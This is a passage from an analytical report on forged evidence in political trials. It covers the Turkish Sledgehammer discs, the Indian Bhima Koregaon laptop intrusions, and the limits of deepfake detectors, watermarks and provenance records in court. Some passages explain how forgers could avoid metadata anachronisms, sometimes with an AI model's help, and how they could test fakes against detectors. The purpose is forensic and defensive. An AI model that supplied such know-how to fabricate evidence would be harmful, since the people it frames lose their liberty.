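All of these percentages are invented. The new records also have gaps. A pilot can switch off the transmitter, so a missing signal is weaker evidence than a customs officer's register. Satellite images don't show what happens inside a flat. The government can usually demand or alter phone companies' records, and outsiders see them mainly through leaks.

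How likely outsiders are to contradict a forgery also depends heavily on the kind of story. A secret flight to a foreign capital would involve airports, border guards and hotels, whose records could show that it never happened. A voice message that an activist supposedly sent from his kitchen involves only two phones and a network operator, all within the country, and the police may already hold both phones. No foreign official could have a record of it, so a forger who sticks to private messages has much less to fear from outsiders.

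## Forged computer files in Turkey and India

A foreign official can check little in an internal document or a private message. But if it is a computer file, it also contains records of the software that made it, and the computer that held it may contain records of how it got there. Anyone with an exact copy can examine both. Defence lawyers in Turkey and India hired the same American firm, Arsenal Consulting, to do this in two large political cases.

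The files in both cases predate current generative tools. Neither country was a full autocracy at the time, since both held competitive elections and had some newspapers and judges willing to contradict the government. Forensic proof therefore had a better chance of working there than in a dictatorship.

### The Sledgehammer discs

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf reported that generals had plotted in 2003 to overthrow the government of the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had won power a few months earlier. The plotters, whose plan was code-named Sledgehammer (*Balyoz* in Turkish), had supposedly meant to bomb two Istanbul mosques, shoot down a Turkish jet to stir up a crisis with Greece, and appoint their own cabinet. An anonymous source had given discs to a Taraf reporter, Mehmet Baransu, who later handed prosecutors a suitcase. *Petition to the United Nations Working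 Group on Arbitrary Detention* (Genser and Fletcher, 2012) lists its contents as 2,229 pages of documents, 19 CDs and ten audio cassettes.

Much of the material in the suitcase was genuine. In March 2003 General Çetin Doğan, the commander of the First Army, led a three-day seminar in which 162 officers discussed how to handle extreme situations, and he ordered it recorded. Both sides accepted the tapes, the paper documents and 16 of the 19 CDs as authentic. But nobody on the tapes mentions a plan called Sledgehammer, and the coup documents existed only as unsigned files on two of the disputed CDs, numbers 11 and 17.

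Disc 11 held 282 files, about 130 of which also appeared on undisputed discs. If the defence was right, the forger had mixed false files with real ones from a stolen military archive, which would have saved work and made the false files more believable. Prosecutors quoted genuine remarks from the seminar next to similar passages in the coup documents, and treated the resemblance as proof that the seminar had been a rehearsal for the coup. A forger who had the seminar tapes could have written those passages to match the remarks.

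### Dating the discs

For most of the case, the defence could not test the files. The court withheld exact copies of the discs until November 2011, 22 months after prosecutors obtained them, on the grounds that the case file already contained enough expert reports. Doğan's lawyer hired the American examiners in February 2012, and they reached a conclusion five weeks later.

Arsenal Consulting's *Preliminary Report* (2012) first uses hash values to confirm that the copies were sound. A hash value is a long number calculated from all the data on a disc, and it changes if any of the data changes. The examiners then searched the 337 Microsoft Office documents on the three disputed discs for things that did not exist in 2003.

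One clue was the typeface Calibri, which Microsoft first offered to the public in mid-2006, in a trial version of Office 2007. The examiners found references to Calibri in 67 documents with recorded last-saved dates in 2002 or 2003. The references sit in a part of the file that readers never see, and they can remain there even if no visible letter uses the typeface, so the forger could have proofread every page without noticing them. According to the Boston University magazine Bostonia, one of the examiners, Lodrina Cherne, spent weeks tracking down knowledgeable people at Microsoft and testing the versions of Office in use in 2003.

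The other was a file format. Nine PowerPoint presentations, all supposedly last saved in February 2003, contained 1,692 small compressed packages with 6,274 references to the XML schemas of Office 2007, which are published rules for how a program should store a document. The addresses of these schemas include the year 2006 and use an internet domain, openxmlformats.org, that nobody had registered before 25 October 2005. Only five of the nine presentations are distinct, because four appear on both discs, and one accounts for 5,774 of the references. But any one of these references would be enough to show that the date was false.

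The two searches found a total of 76 documents with false dates. The examiners then checked the discs. Disc 11 was dated 5 March 2003 and disc 17 was dated 4 March 2003, and each had been written in a single session. A disc written in one session cannot be older than its newest file, so neither disc could date from before mid-2006.

Each step relies on the fact that a document cannot be older than something it contains. The method gives only the earliest possible date and does not identify the forger. It also does not show whether the content was false, because somebody could have copied a genuine plan from 2003 into a new file and given it the old date. Genser and Fletcher mention copying from a newer document as one possible source of the traces.

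The wording of the documents closes most of that gap, because the defence found many names and facts in them that nobody could have known in 2003. The table uses examples from Genser and Fletcher to compare the recorded dates of some files with the earliest dates their contents allow.

| Clue | Recorded date | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|
| Calibri in the main coup plan | December 2002 | Mid-2006 |
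| A youth association named in the main coup plan | December 2002 | 2006 |
| An amendment to a military law, cited by date and number | April 2003 | June 2005 |
| The hospital Medical Park Sultangazi | February 2003 | July 2008 |
| The drug company Yeni Recordati | February 2003 | July 2009 |
| 120 files and folders on a hard disk from a naval base | April 2004 | July 2009 |

The main plan listed an association that did not exist in 2002 as a likely supporter of the coup, so it cannot be a faithful copy of a plan from that year. The names of the hospital and the drug company also show that at least some of the forging took place not long before the suitcase appeared, which is much later than the typeface alone would suggest.

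The examiners needed a different technique for the hard disk in the last row. Police found the disk in December 2010 at the Gölcük naval base, after an anonymous tip. A file's visible date comes from the computer's clock, which anyone can reset, but the disk's file system also keeps its own records. The examiners found from these records that the files could not have been on the disk before 28 July 2009. They thought somebody had most likely connected the disk to a computer with its clock set back, copied the files and returned the disk to its usual place.

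The documents also put people in the wrong places. They placed naval officer Barbaros Büyüksağnak at planning meetings in Ankara in December 2002 and January 2003, when he was posted to Rome, and the border police confirmed that he had not been in Turkey. They called him Yaşar Barbaros, although his military records did not include the name Yaşar until 2007. Another supposed author, Nuri Alacalı, was at the US Naval War College in Rhode Island, and two more were on a ship in a rescue exercise off Israel. Outside facts of this kind had discredited the Moscow trials, and foreign navies could have confirmed several of the facts in the Turkish case.

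Arsenal Consulting and the Turkish and German experts who confirmed its findings were all working for the defence, which wanted a particular answer. But anyone with a copy of the same files could search them for the word "Calibri", so a false claim about the search would have been easy to expose.

### The court's answer

On 29 March 2012, eight days after the date of Arsenal's report, the prosecutor told the court that the discs dated from 2003 and that no further analysis was necessary. The judges agreed the same day that new experts would add nothing. Under Turkish law, a court is bound only by the findings of experts it has appointed, so by appointing none the judges avoided having to address the forgery.

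On 21 September 2012 the court convicted 327 defendants, by the Turkish government's count, and sentenced Doğan and two other former commanders to 20 years each. It gave its reasons months later, in 1,435 pages. Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces* reports the judges' explanation of the Office 2007 traces. They said that opening a document written to a CD in 2003 on a computer with Office 2007 makes it look as if it was saved in 2007, and that experts had verified this.

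The explanation fails for three reasons. Opening a file on a finished disc does not alter the disc. The examiners had searched the stored data directly, so how any version of Office displayed it made no difference. The judges also misunderstood the problem, which was that files with recorded dates from 2002 and 2003 had hidden contents from later. If somebody had opened the files in Office 2007, saved them and written them to a new disc, that would explain the traces, but then the disc would not be from 2003.

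The judges also had to explain why the coup never took place. They pointed to Doğan's heart operation in May 2003 and his retirement that August. His lawyer replied that everyone had known since 2002 that he was due to retire.

### Help from abroad

The defendants' families took the case to the United Nations in September 2012. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention's opinion, *250 detained defendants in the Balyoz or “Sledgehammer” cases v. Turkey* (2013), found that Turkey was holding 250 people arbitrarily and that they should have a right to compensation. The Working Group did not examine the discs. It relied largely on Turkey's failure to answer specific complaints, including that the court had refused to consider three defence reports on the digital evidence, had not appointed its own expert, and had refused to hear two senior generals, one of whom had supposedly stopped the coup.

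The opinion therefore addressed the fairness of the trial, not forgery. The Turkish government argued that weighing evidence was a matter for national judges and that the case was still under appeal. In October 2013, more than a year after Arsenal's report became public, Turkey's highest appeal court upheld most of the convictions.

### What reversed the convictions

In June 2014 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the Sledgehammer trial had violated the defendants' rights, and those in prison went free. An expert report had found the digital data false, and at the retrial the prosecutor himself asked for acquittals and a criminal investigation of the forgers. The court acquitted all 236 defendants on 31 March 2015 (Şahin, 2015, *Court acquits all 236 suspects in Sledgehammer coup trial*).

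The important change since 2012 was the end of the alliance between the AKP and the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim preacher living in the United States. Many Turkish police officers, prosecutors and judges were Gülen's followers, and his movement's newspapers had championed the coup trials. In December 2013 police and prosecutors began arresting people close to the government in a corruption inquiry. Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan treated this as an attack by the movement, and the alliance collapsed. In 2014 the government abolished the special courts that had heard Sledgehammer and similar cases. Baransu went to jail in March 2015 on suspicion of helping to frame the officers. Later that month Erdoğan, by then president, said that Gülenist infiltrators had deceived the whole nation.

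Şahin's article appeared in Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, and repeats the government's account of who was to blame. The movement's supporters deny forging the files. The government's account was also convenient for Erdoğan. In August 2012 he had led the council that forced 40 generals and admirals to retire, 34 of them defendants in this trial, yet in 2015 he said he had never been happy about the arrests.

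The break with Gülen explains more of the reversal than the forensic evidence does. The defence had pointed out wrong names and dates since 2010, and the typeface since early 2012, but persuaded neither the trial court nor the appeal court. The prosecutors changed their position only after the government had its own reasons to blame the people who had built the case. Courts also overturned the convictions in the parallel Ergenekon coup trials after the break, although those convictions rested on different evidence.

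Two facts count against a purely political explanation. The Constitutional Court had begun to accept complaints from individuals only in September 2012 and could not take up this one until the ordinary appeals were over, so it could hardly have ruled much before mid-2014. Nor was it simply obeying the government, whose ban on Twitter it had ordered lifted in April 2014. An independent court might have ruled the same way without the quarrel. But the retrial took place in an ordinary criminal court, with a prosecutor who no longer defended the evidence, and that is hard to imagine while the alliance lasted.

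The forensics still had some effect on the outcome. A government that wanted to free the officers could have pardoned them or passed an amnesty, but they would have remained officially guilty. Because the examiners had shown that the dates were false, the court could acquit them, and nobody could easily revive the charges.

By then the officers had spent years in prison because of the false files, and the commander of the armed forces had resigned in protest in 2011 with the heads of the army, navy and air force. In the earlier inequality, the benefit (B) came at once, while the loss (L) came years later and fell on the people who had lost a power struggle.

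### The letters on Rona Wilson's laptop

On 1 January 2018 mobs attacked Dalits, who belong to the lowest groups in the Hindu caste system, as they gathered at Bhima Koregaon, a village near the Indian city of Pune, to mark the anniversary of a battle. Police in Pune blamed the violence on speeches the day before at a meeting called Elgar Parishad, and said a banned Maoist party was behind it. In April 2018 they searched the Delhi home of Rona Wilson, who campaigned for the release of political prisoners, and took his laptop. They said it held letters about Maoist business, including one that discussed assassinating Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The authorities eventually arrested sixteen people, including lawyers, academics, a poet and a priest, all of whom deny the charges.

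Wilson's lawyers obtained a copy of his drive and sent it to Arsenal, which examined it for free. In February 2021 Arsenal reported that an intruder had controlled the laptop for 22 months, from 13 June 2016 until the police seized it. On the first day, Wilson had opened an attachment emailed from the account of the poet Varavara Rao, later a fellow defendant. The attachment installed NetWire, a program for watching and controlling another person's computer remotely. The intruder used this access to create a hidden folder and put ten letters in it. A few weeks later Arsenal reported that the same intruder had delivered another 22 files.

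The examiners could not rely on an impossible date this time, because most of the letters described recent events and supposedly came from the same period as the intrusion. Instead they checked the laptop for the traces Windows tends to leave when a person opens a document, such as an entry in a list of recent files or an automatically created shortcut. Arsenal found no sign that anyone at the laptop had ever opened the letters or the hidden folder. It also found that the author had used a newer version of Word than the one Wilson had.

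Missing traces are weak evidence on their own, since a careful conspirator might delete them, and people do keep files they never open. The case is much stronger because the examiners also found traces of the delivery. Arsenal's technical article *Forensic Analysis of the NetWire Stack* disputes the common view that nobody can show that an intruder using NetWire placed particular files on a computer. The "stack" is a part of memory where a running program keeps its current work. The article mentions, without naming it, a prosecution that used documents an intruder had delivered in this way, and the description fits Wilson's case.

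Arsenal later reported similar intrusions into the computers of two other defendants, the lawyer Surendra Gadling and the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, who worked with indigenous communities. It said that on 11 June 2019, the day before police seized Swamy's computer, the intruder tried to erase the evidence of the hacking. If that is right, the intruder probably knew about the raid in advance.

### From the hackers to the police

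A forensic examiner can show that somebody planted a file without being able to tell who did it. In February 2022 researchers at the American security company SentinelOne described a group of hackers, which they called ModifiedElephant, that had spent about ten years targeting Indian activists, journalists and lawyers. Four months later they alleged that a recovery address and telephone number, which allow a user to regain control of a locked account, had appeared on the hacked email accounts of Wilson, Rao and a third defendant, the university teacher Hany Babu. They linked these details to a police official in Pune who was closely involved in the case.

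An employee of an email provider supplied the information, so a technology company's records provided evidence that might otherwise have come from an insider. No court has tested the alleged link. It suggests that somebody with access to the official's details controlled the accounts, but it does not directly show who put the letters on the laptop.

The National Investigation Agency (NIA), the federal counter-terrorism agency that took over the case in January 2020, rejects Arsenal's findings. It says that a government laboratory found no malware on the devices and that a private foreign firm has no standing to give an opinion in the case. Outside specialists whom The Washington Post consulted thought Arsenal's conclusions were sound. Arsenal also published enough detail for others to check its reasoning, while the NIA has mostly just denied the findings. On the published evidence, Arsenal's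 account is much more likely, but the dispute remains unsettled in court.

### Eight years of bail hearings

The main reason is the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, under which the NIA is prosecuting the sixteen. The Act forbids bail when the police case, taken as it stands, gives reasonable grounds to believe the accusation. India's Supreme Court held in 2019 that judges deciding on bail should not closely examine whether the evidence is admissible. A defendant who says the evidence is forged must therefore usually wait for the trial to prove it, and the same evidence keeps him in prison until then.

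Stan Swamy was 83 and had Parkinson's disease when the NIA arrested him in October 2020, and the courts refused him bail. He died in a Mumbai hospital on 5 July 2021, while his lawyers were still asking for his release. Arsenal's findings about his computer became public in December 2022, 17 months after his death.

The others gradually won bail, mostly for reasons unrelated to the forgery. Sudha Bharadwaj, a lawyer, left prison in December 2021 because the court that had extended the time for the investigation had no power to do so. Rao received bail in 2022 because of his age and health. In July 2023 the Supreme Court released Vernon Gonsalves and Arun Ferreira after examining the evidence more closely than usual. It noted that the letters mentioning them had come from other people's devices and had little value against them, but it did not decide whether the letters were forged. The Bombay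 High Court released Wilson in January 2025, after six and a half years in prison, because the special court had not yet framed charges and the prosecution had listed more than 300 witnesses. Hany Babu followed in December 2025, after more than five years.

No trial had begun by January 2025, because in Indian procedure a judge must frame the charges before the trial opens and witnesses testify, and that had not happened. The case was still before the special court in Mumbai in August 2026, when the NIA tried to have the bail of Bharadwaj, Rao, Gonsalves and Ferreira cancelled, saying they had attended a meeting at the Mumbai Press Club where other defendants were present. The judge refused, remarking that the defendants also met each other in the courtroom at hearings. Joshi's report of the ruling, *NIA Court Rejects Bail Cancellation Plea Against Sudha Bharadwaj, 3 Others*, mentions no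 testimony.

Police also accuse Gadling in a separate arson case from 2016. On 21 July 2026, a third Supreme Court judge withdrew from hearing his request for bail in that case (Bakshi, *Third Supreme Court Judge Recuses From Hearing Surendra Gadling's Bail Plea*, 2026). The court then set the hearing for 14 October (Hindustan Times, *2016 arson case*, 2026). Even if the letters lost all their value as evidence, a second charge like this could keep a defendant in prison.

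The Turkish court considered the forensic evidence and rejected it with a bad argument, while the Indian courts have mostly not considered it. For the authorities, delay has an advantage over a bad judgment because it gives critics no written reasoning to challenge. Arsenal produced proof of similar quality in both countries. All the Turkish defendants went free after the government fell out with the people it blamed for the forgery. The Indian government has had no such break with its investigators, and the prosecution continues. Two cases cannot prove that the political break decided the outcome in Turkey, and a future Indian court may still accept Arsenal's findings.

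### What generative tools would have changed

A language model would have been most useful for the wording of the false documents. The Sledgehammer forgers misspelled officers' names and got their ranks wrong, sometimes even for the supposed author of the document. They also used a heading style that the army adopted only in 2008. In 2018, the Indian Supreme Court judge D. Y. Chandrachud drew attention to a letter that police attributed to Bharadwaj. Her lawyers said it contained 17 word forms typical of Marathi, a language she did not normally use. A model would probably have avoided these errors, as well as "Goldos" in the Slánský transcript.

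Anachronisms in the content are somewhat harder to remove, because a model can catch them only if it has reliable information about 2003. Büyüksağnak's extra first name suggests that the forgers worked from personnel records made in 2007 or later, and a model given the same records would have repeated the mistake. A model would also have needed an officer's posting history, and perhaps the border police's files, to avoid placing him in Ankara while he was in Rome.

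The Calibri error came from the software used to make the files, not from their wording. A model can write a perfect document for 2003, but somebody still has to save it as a file, and the program that does so leaves its own traces. The earlier formula for contradictions treated each false detail as a separate risk. Here a single choice of software put the same mistake into 67 documents, so one discovery discredited all of them.

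A careful forger could have avoided this without AI by using an old computer with an old copy of Office and its clock set back. The forger lacked the knowledge to do so, which an AI model that can program could supply. If asked to review the plan, the model would very likely warn about typefaces, because the Sledgehammer case is now well known, and it could write a script to search every file for anything newer than 2003. Traces inside a file are therefore less reliable for detecting forgery than traces outside it, although media generators themselves affect neither.

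The traces outside the file are harder to fake because they lie in several places, and the forger may not know about all of them. An intruder who plants a flawless letter on a laptop still has to break in, and he leaves behind the email, the malware and the record of the delivery. He also has to make it look as if the laptop's owner wrote and read the letter, which means inventing months of ordinary use that fit everything else on the machine. AI could help with this too, by writing better malware or a more thorough clean-up program, though on Swamy's computer the clean-up became part of the evidence.

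Other records are beyond the intruder's reach. Changing Wilson's laptop could not have removed the recovery number from an email company's files or the stamps from an officer's passport. Police who already hold a suspect's laptop can add files to it without malware. The defence can detect this only if it obtains an exact copy of the drive and a hash value recorded at the moment of seizure.

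## Detecting AI-made evidence when the state holds the original

The forensic examiners in the Turkish and Indian cases could prove that files were false because they had exact copies of the discs and drives. Defendants in political trials often get much less, perhaps a recording that the prosecutor plays once in court. A detector, software that estimates whether AI made or altered a media file, seems to help here because it needs only the recording.

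### How detectors work

Developers train most detectors on large collections of files labelled genuine or fake. The detector adjusts until it scores the fakes higher than the genuine files. It may rely on the edge where a new face meets the old skin, on regular patterns that a generator leaves in fine texture, or on small mismatches between lips and sound. The developers don't choose these features, so a detector can also learn something irrelevant. If every genuine clip came from one news channel, for example, it might learn to recognise that channel. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) warns that unrealistic flaws and imbalances in test collections may inflate reported accuracy.

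A detector gives each file a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent. With an AUC of 80 per cent, the genuine file gets the higher score in one pair out of five.

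### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Detectors do very well on long-used research datasets. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a detector called DFDT reaches an AUC of about 99 per cent on two standard sets of manipulated faces, but about 80 per cent on WildDeepfake, a set of clips from the internet.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that people had posted on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of the best openly available detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. That is enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to about the level of guessing. Commercial products did better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*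 (2026) notes that none of them reached 90 per cent accuracy on this collection, and that human forensic analysts did better still. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), the results were also well below the figures in the vendors' marketing.

Detectors have improved since 2024, and those that researchers retrained on the new material did better. But generators have also improved, and a detector trained on the output of last year's generators may miss the output of this year's.

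Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 fake images with recent methods and tested a range of detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60 per cent, and the worst scored 50 per cent. The code is hosted under the name of Sumsub, which sells identity checks and so has an interest in the subject, but anyone can download it and repeat the test.

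Pirogov and Artemev also found that ordinary JPEG compression could make detectors much worse. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that the eye hardly notices, and some of a generator's traces are in that detail. Messaging apps compress most of what people send, so an AI-made voice message or photograph has often lost some of its generator's traces by the time it reaches a court, without anyone meaning to hide them.

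Re-recording probably does more damage. If an officer plays a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone, the new file contains room echo, background noise and the effects of the phone's processing. These can hide the traces left by the generator. They can also make a genuine recording look suspicious, as compression probably did with the minister's confession in Myanmar.

*What I See is What I Hear* reports that detectors get worse on material unlike their training data, so a detector trained mostly on English should do worse on Burmese or Azerbaijani speech. An average over 52 languages can hide large differences between them. Many political prosecutions take place in languages for which there is little commercial reason to build a detector.

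Police can also test a forgery before they use it. Suppose they have the same detector as the court, and it catches 90 per cent of fakes. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts passes is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.9^22). The real chance is probably lower, because forgeries from the same generator leave similar traces, but the police can switch generators. Once a forgery passes, the prosecutor can truthfully tell the court that the detector did not flag the exhibit.

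### How well people do

Most judges will listen to a recording and decide for themselves whether it is authentic. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested how well people make such judgments by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-made (their summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, and below it on video and text. Legal training made no difference, and people were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

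A score below chance means that some of the items misled people, so a different set of 28 might have produced a better result. The direction of the errors is more worrying for defendants. Participants too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fake. In a political trial, the first error would make people more likely to believe a forged phone call, and the second would make them more likely to reject a bystander's film of what the police did.

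Knowing the speaker may not help much either. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 civil case in Virginia, the defendant said that an audio recording was a deepfake. The court accepted it as authentic because a witness who knew his voice identified it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the US federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), objected that deepfakes can fool people who know the speaker. Listeners can also mistake a real recording for a fake, as probably happened when a historian doubted the Myanmar minister's voice.

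### When a flag is wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong in a large share of the cases it flags. Suppose a court receives 100 exhibits, ten of them fake, and its detector catches 90 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files. On average, it will flag nine fakes and 4.5 of the 90 genuine files, so about one flag in three will be wrong (4.5 out of 13.5).

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of fakes, and for a weaker detector that catches 70 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of genuine files. All the rates are invented, but the weaker detector's may be closer to what a court can expect with compressed recordings.

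| Fakes in 100 exhibits | Good detector: flags that are wrong | Good detector: fakes among files it passes | Weak detector: flags that are wrong | Weak detector: fakes among files it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.1% | 97% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 33% | 1% | 72% | 4% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 22% | 27% |

In an ordinary court, where few exhibits are fake, the main danger is that a detector will discredit genuine evidence. But if the police forge half of their recordings, more than a quarter of the files that the weak detector passes are fake, and the main danger is that the court will accept them as genuine. Nobody knows what share of police recordings is forged in a given country, and a judge who trusts the police will assume that it is low.

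Many detectors report a probability, such as "86 per cent likely to be fake", but this doesn't solve the problem because the program has no information about how common fakes are in the court where it is used. An article in the committee's papers also criticises such scores for leaving out other explanations, such as compression or odd lighting. A conventional examiner who finds a trace on a computer would be expected to consider other explanations.

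### Provenance records and watermarks

Since detection is unreliable, some companies have tried to label files at creation. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing which device or program made the file and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of the image, adds details such as the time, and signs the result with a secret key stored in the camera. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

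A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that a generator puts in its output. It identifies fakes, whereas a provenance record can also help authenticate a genuine file.

Neither is much use when it is missing. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined C2PA or related efforts, but Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose Forbes article is also in the committee's papers, wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence carried no provenance data. A file may lack a record because it came from a cheap phone, because the record was lost in a screenshot, or because the owner removed it to protect the person who filmed.

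A missing watermark does not prove that a video is real. Soon after OpenAI released its video generator Sora, other companies offered free tools to remove its visible watermark. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, used one on 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots whether AI had made them. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Gemini 78 per cent. Chatbots are not specialised detectors, but an official without a laboratory might well ask one. A security service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can make videos that never had a watermark.

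Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI who works on provenance, told the committee in October 2026 that each company has its own watermarking system, so no universal check exists. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that she also said she did not believe there would be a scientific way to detect AI images in the future. OpenAI makes such images and helps develop the labels, so she is well informed but not neutral.

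A valid provenance record can mislead. If someone photographs an AI-made picture on a monitor, the record will correctly show that the phone took a photograph at that time. A coerced confession filmed on a camera that signs its files would also have a valid record. Police who have seized a phone can make new signed files with it, although the dates will fall after the arrest unless they can also falsify the timestamps. The signature is also only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key, and a government may be able to pressure a domestic manufacturer.

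### What the prosecution holds

Daniel, who has examined digital evidence for more than sixteen years, considers examining the source device the only method that consistently works when the two sides seriously dispute a photograph or video. On a phone, a genuine photograph sits among thousands of others, with a file name in sequence and entries in the operating system's records. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database, notifications and backups contain no trace of it, the screenshot is probably fake.

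In a political case, the police usually have the phone and may also have the original file, the record of who handled it, and the country's only accredited laboratory. The table lists what a defence expert needs to examine a recording properly, and what survives if the court provides only a copy made by playing the original and recording it again.

| What the expert needs | What it can show | What survives in a re-recorded copy |
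|---|---|---|
| The original file in its first format | The program that wrote it, its dates and traces of editing | The dates and format of the second recording |
| An exact copy of the whole device, with a hash value from the moment of seizure | Whether the file fits the rest of the device, and whether anyone added it later | Nothing |
| The recording equipment, or test recordings from it | Whether the file has that microphone's or camera's characteristic noise | Faint traces under the noise of the second device |
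| Chain of custody | Who could have altered the file, and when | Nothing |
| Genuine recordings of the speaker from the same period | Differences in pronunciation, rhythm and pitch | The same comparison, less reliably |
| The phone company's or app's records | Whether the call or message took place | Nothing, but the expert may still be able to request them |

The last two rows are the most useful to a defence that has no access to the device, since friends may have old voice messages and a foreign company may keep records. The other rows all depend on the prosecution's cooperation.

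Police could also use re-recording to hide a forgery. They could generate a conversation, play it in a quiet room and record it on an informant's phone. The original file would then be a real phone recording, with correct dates and no sign of editing. An examiner with full access might notice that the voices came from a loudspeaker, but could not find the generated file, because it was never on that phone. The defence would have to show that the informant and the defendant had not met, which might depend on location data or on witnesses whom the same police could pressure.

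Defendants in democracies can face this difficulty too. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-made and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. The court refused, saying that the government would be able to authenticate the recordings by describing the system that produced them and that he could put his argument to the jury. He may have had no case, but he asked for the equipment to find out. Wang and his colleagues propose requiring a challenger to identify a specific reason for suspecting AI, which is hard to find without the original.

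In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had been in a fight with casino security in Nevada said that someone had inserted speech into the surveillance and police footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police department's systems administrator declared that the department could not add sound or pictures to its footage, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's. The court also watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. The outcome was probably right, but the court relied heavily on evidence from the organisations accused of tampering, and the plaintiff had no expert of his own. If the police had forged a recording, their administrator would presumably have signed the same declaration.

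A state can go further and deny outside experts any official standing, as the Turkish judges did with Arsenal and Indian investigators have tried to do.

Human rights groups can get some help from abroad through WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and activists to media forensics specialists. But the specialists may be unable to reach a conclusion if the only available file is a compressed clip from television. A court that serves the government can then treat the challenge as failed rather than demand the original, as a fair court would.

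### How often judges meet deepfakes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their cases as a deepfake. In a memo of 25 March 2026, the Center reported that 931 judges answered, a response rate of 45 per cent. Fifteen had seen such a challenge, and 914 had not. Ten of the fifteen had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the judges who gave a case type had seen these challenges only in civil cases.

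The survey counts suspicions that somebody raised, so it cannot show how many fakes went unnoticed. Not all the suspicions were about deepfakes. The Center could trace four of the cases, and one was a dispute about a zoomed-in clip. In another, the challenger's expert report arrived too late, so the court never decided whether the video was false.

In a third and much more serious case, in Texas, a government informant gave federal authorities false audiovisual evidence, which led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why, and the court never ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, and the details emerged in open court only at the sentencing hearing on 21 January 2026. Nobody has established that AI made the evidence. Brinsa adds that nothing in the public record suggests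 that a forensic examination exposed the evidence as false.

The falsehood became public because prosecutors in Texas dropped the case and charged the informant. An authoritarian government that wanted the indictment would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the record would then have shown only an ordinary prosecution. Even in the United States, the committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in response to the survey.

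Courts have caught some fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in a video spoke in a monotone, twitched and repeated her expressions. The metadata for one of the videos also listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, although the plaintiffs' account required an iPhone 15 or later. The judge dismissed the case as a sanction. She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

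### The proposed American rule

American federal courts now admit a recording if a reasonable juror could find it genuine, and a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps for alleged deepfakes. The party challenging an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the exhibit was more likely than not authentic. Brinsa reports that under the draft's explanatory note, a witness who recognises the recording would not ordinarily satisfy the second step.

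The rule remains a draft. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put deepfakes off for further study in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), dated 17 May. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project of writing evidence rules for AI. Judges are divided. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55 per cent wanted the rules changed, but only five of the fifteen who had faced one did. The law professor Edward Cheng argues that no new rule is needed, because if fakes become easy to make and hard to detect, people will trust a recording only as far as they trust its source, such as the witness who presents it. In a political trial, that witness is often a police officer.

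Canada has chosen to apply its existing law to AI-made evidence. The Canadian Judicial Council published guidance for judges in October 2026. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance is not binding and relies on familiar tools, including chain of custody and cross-examination.

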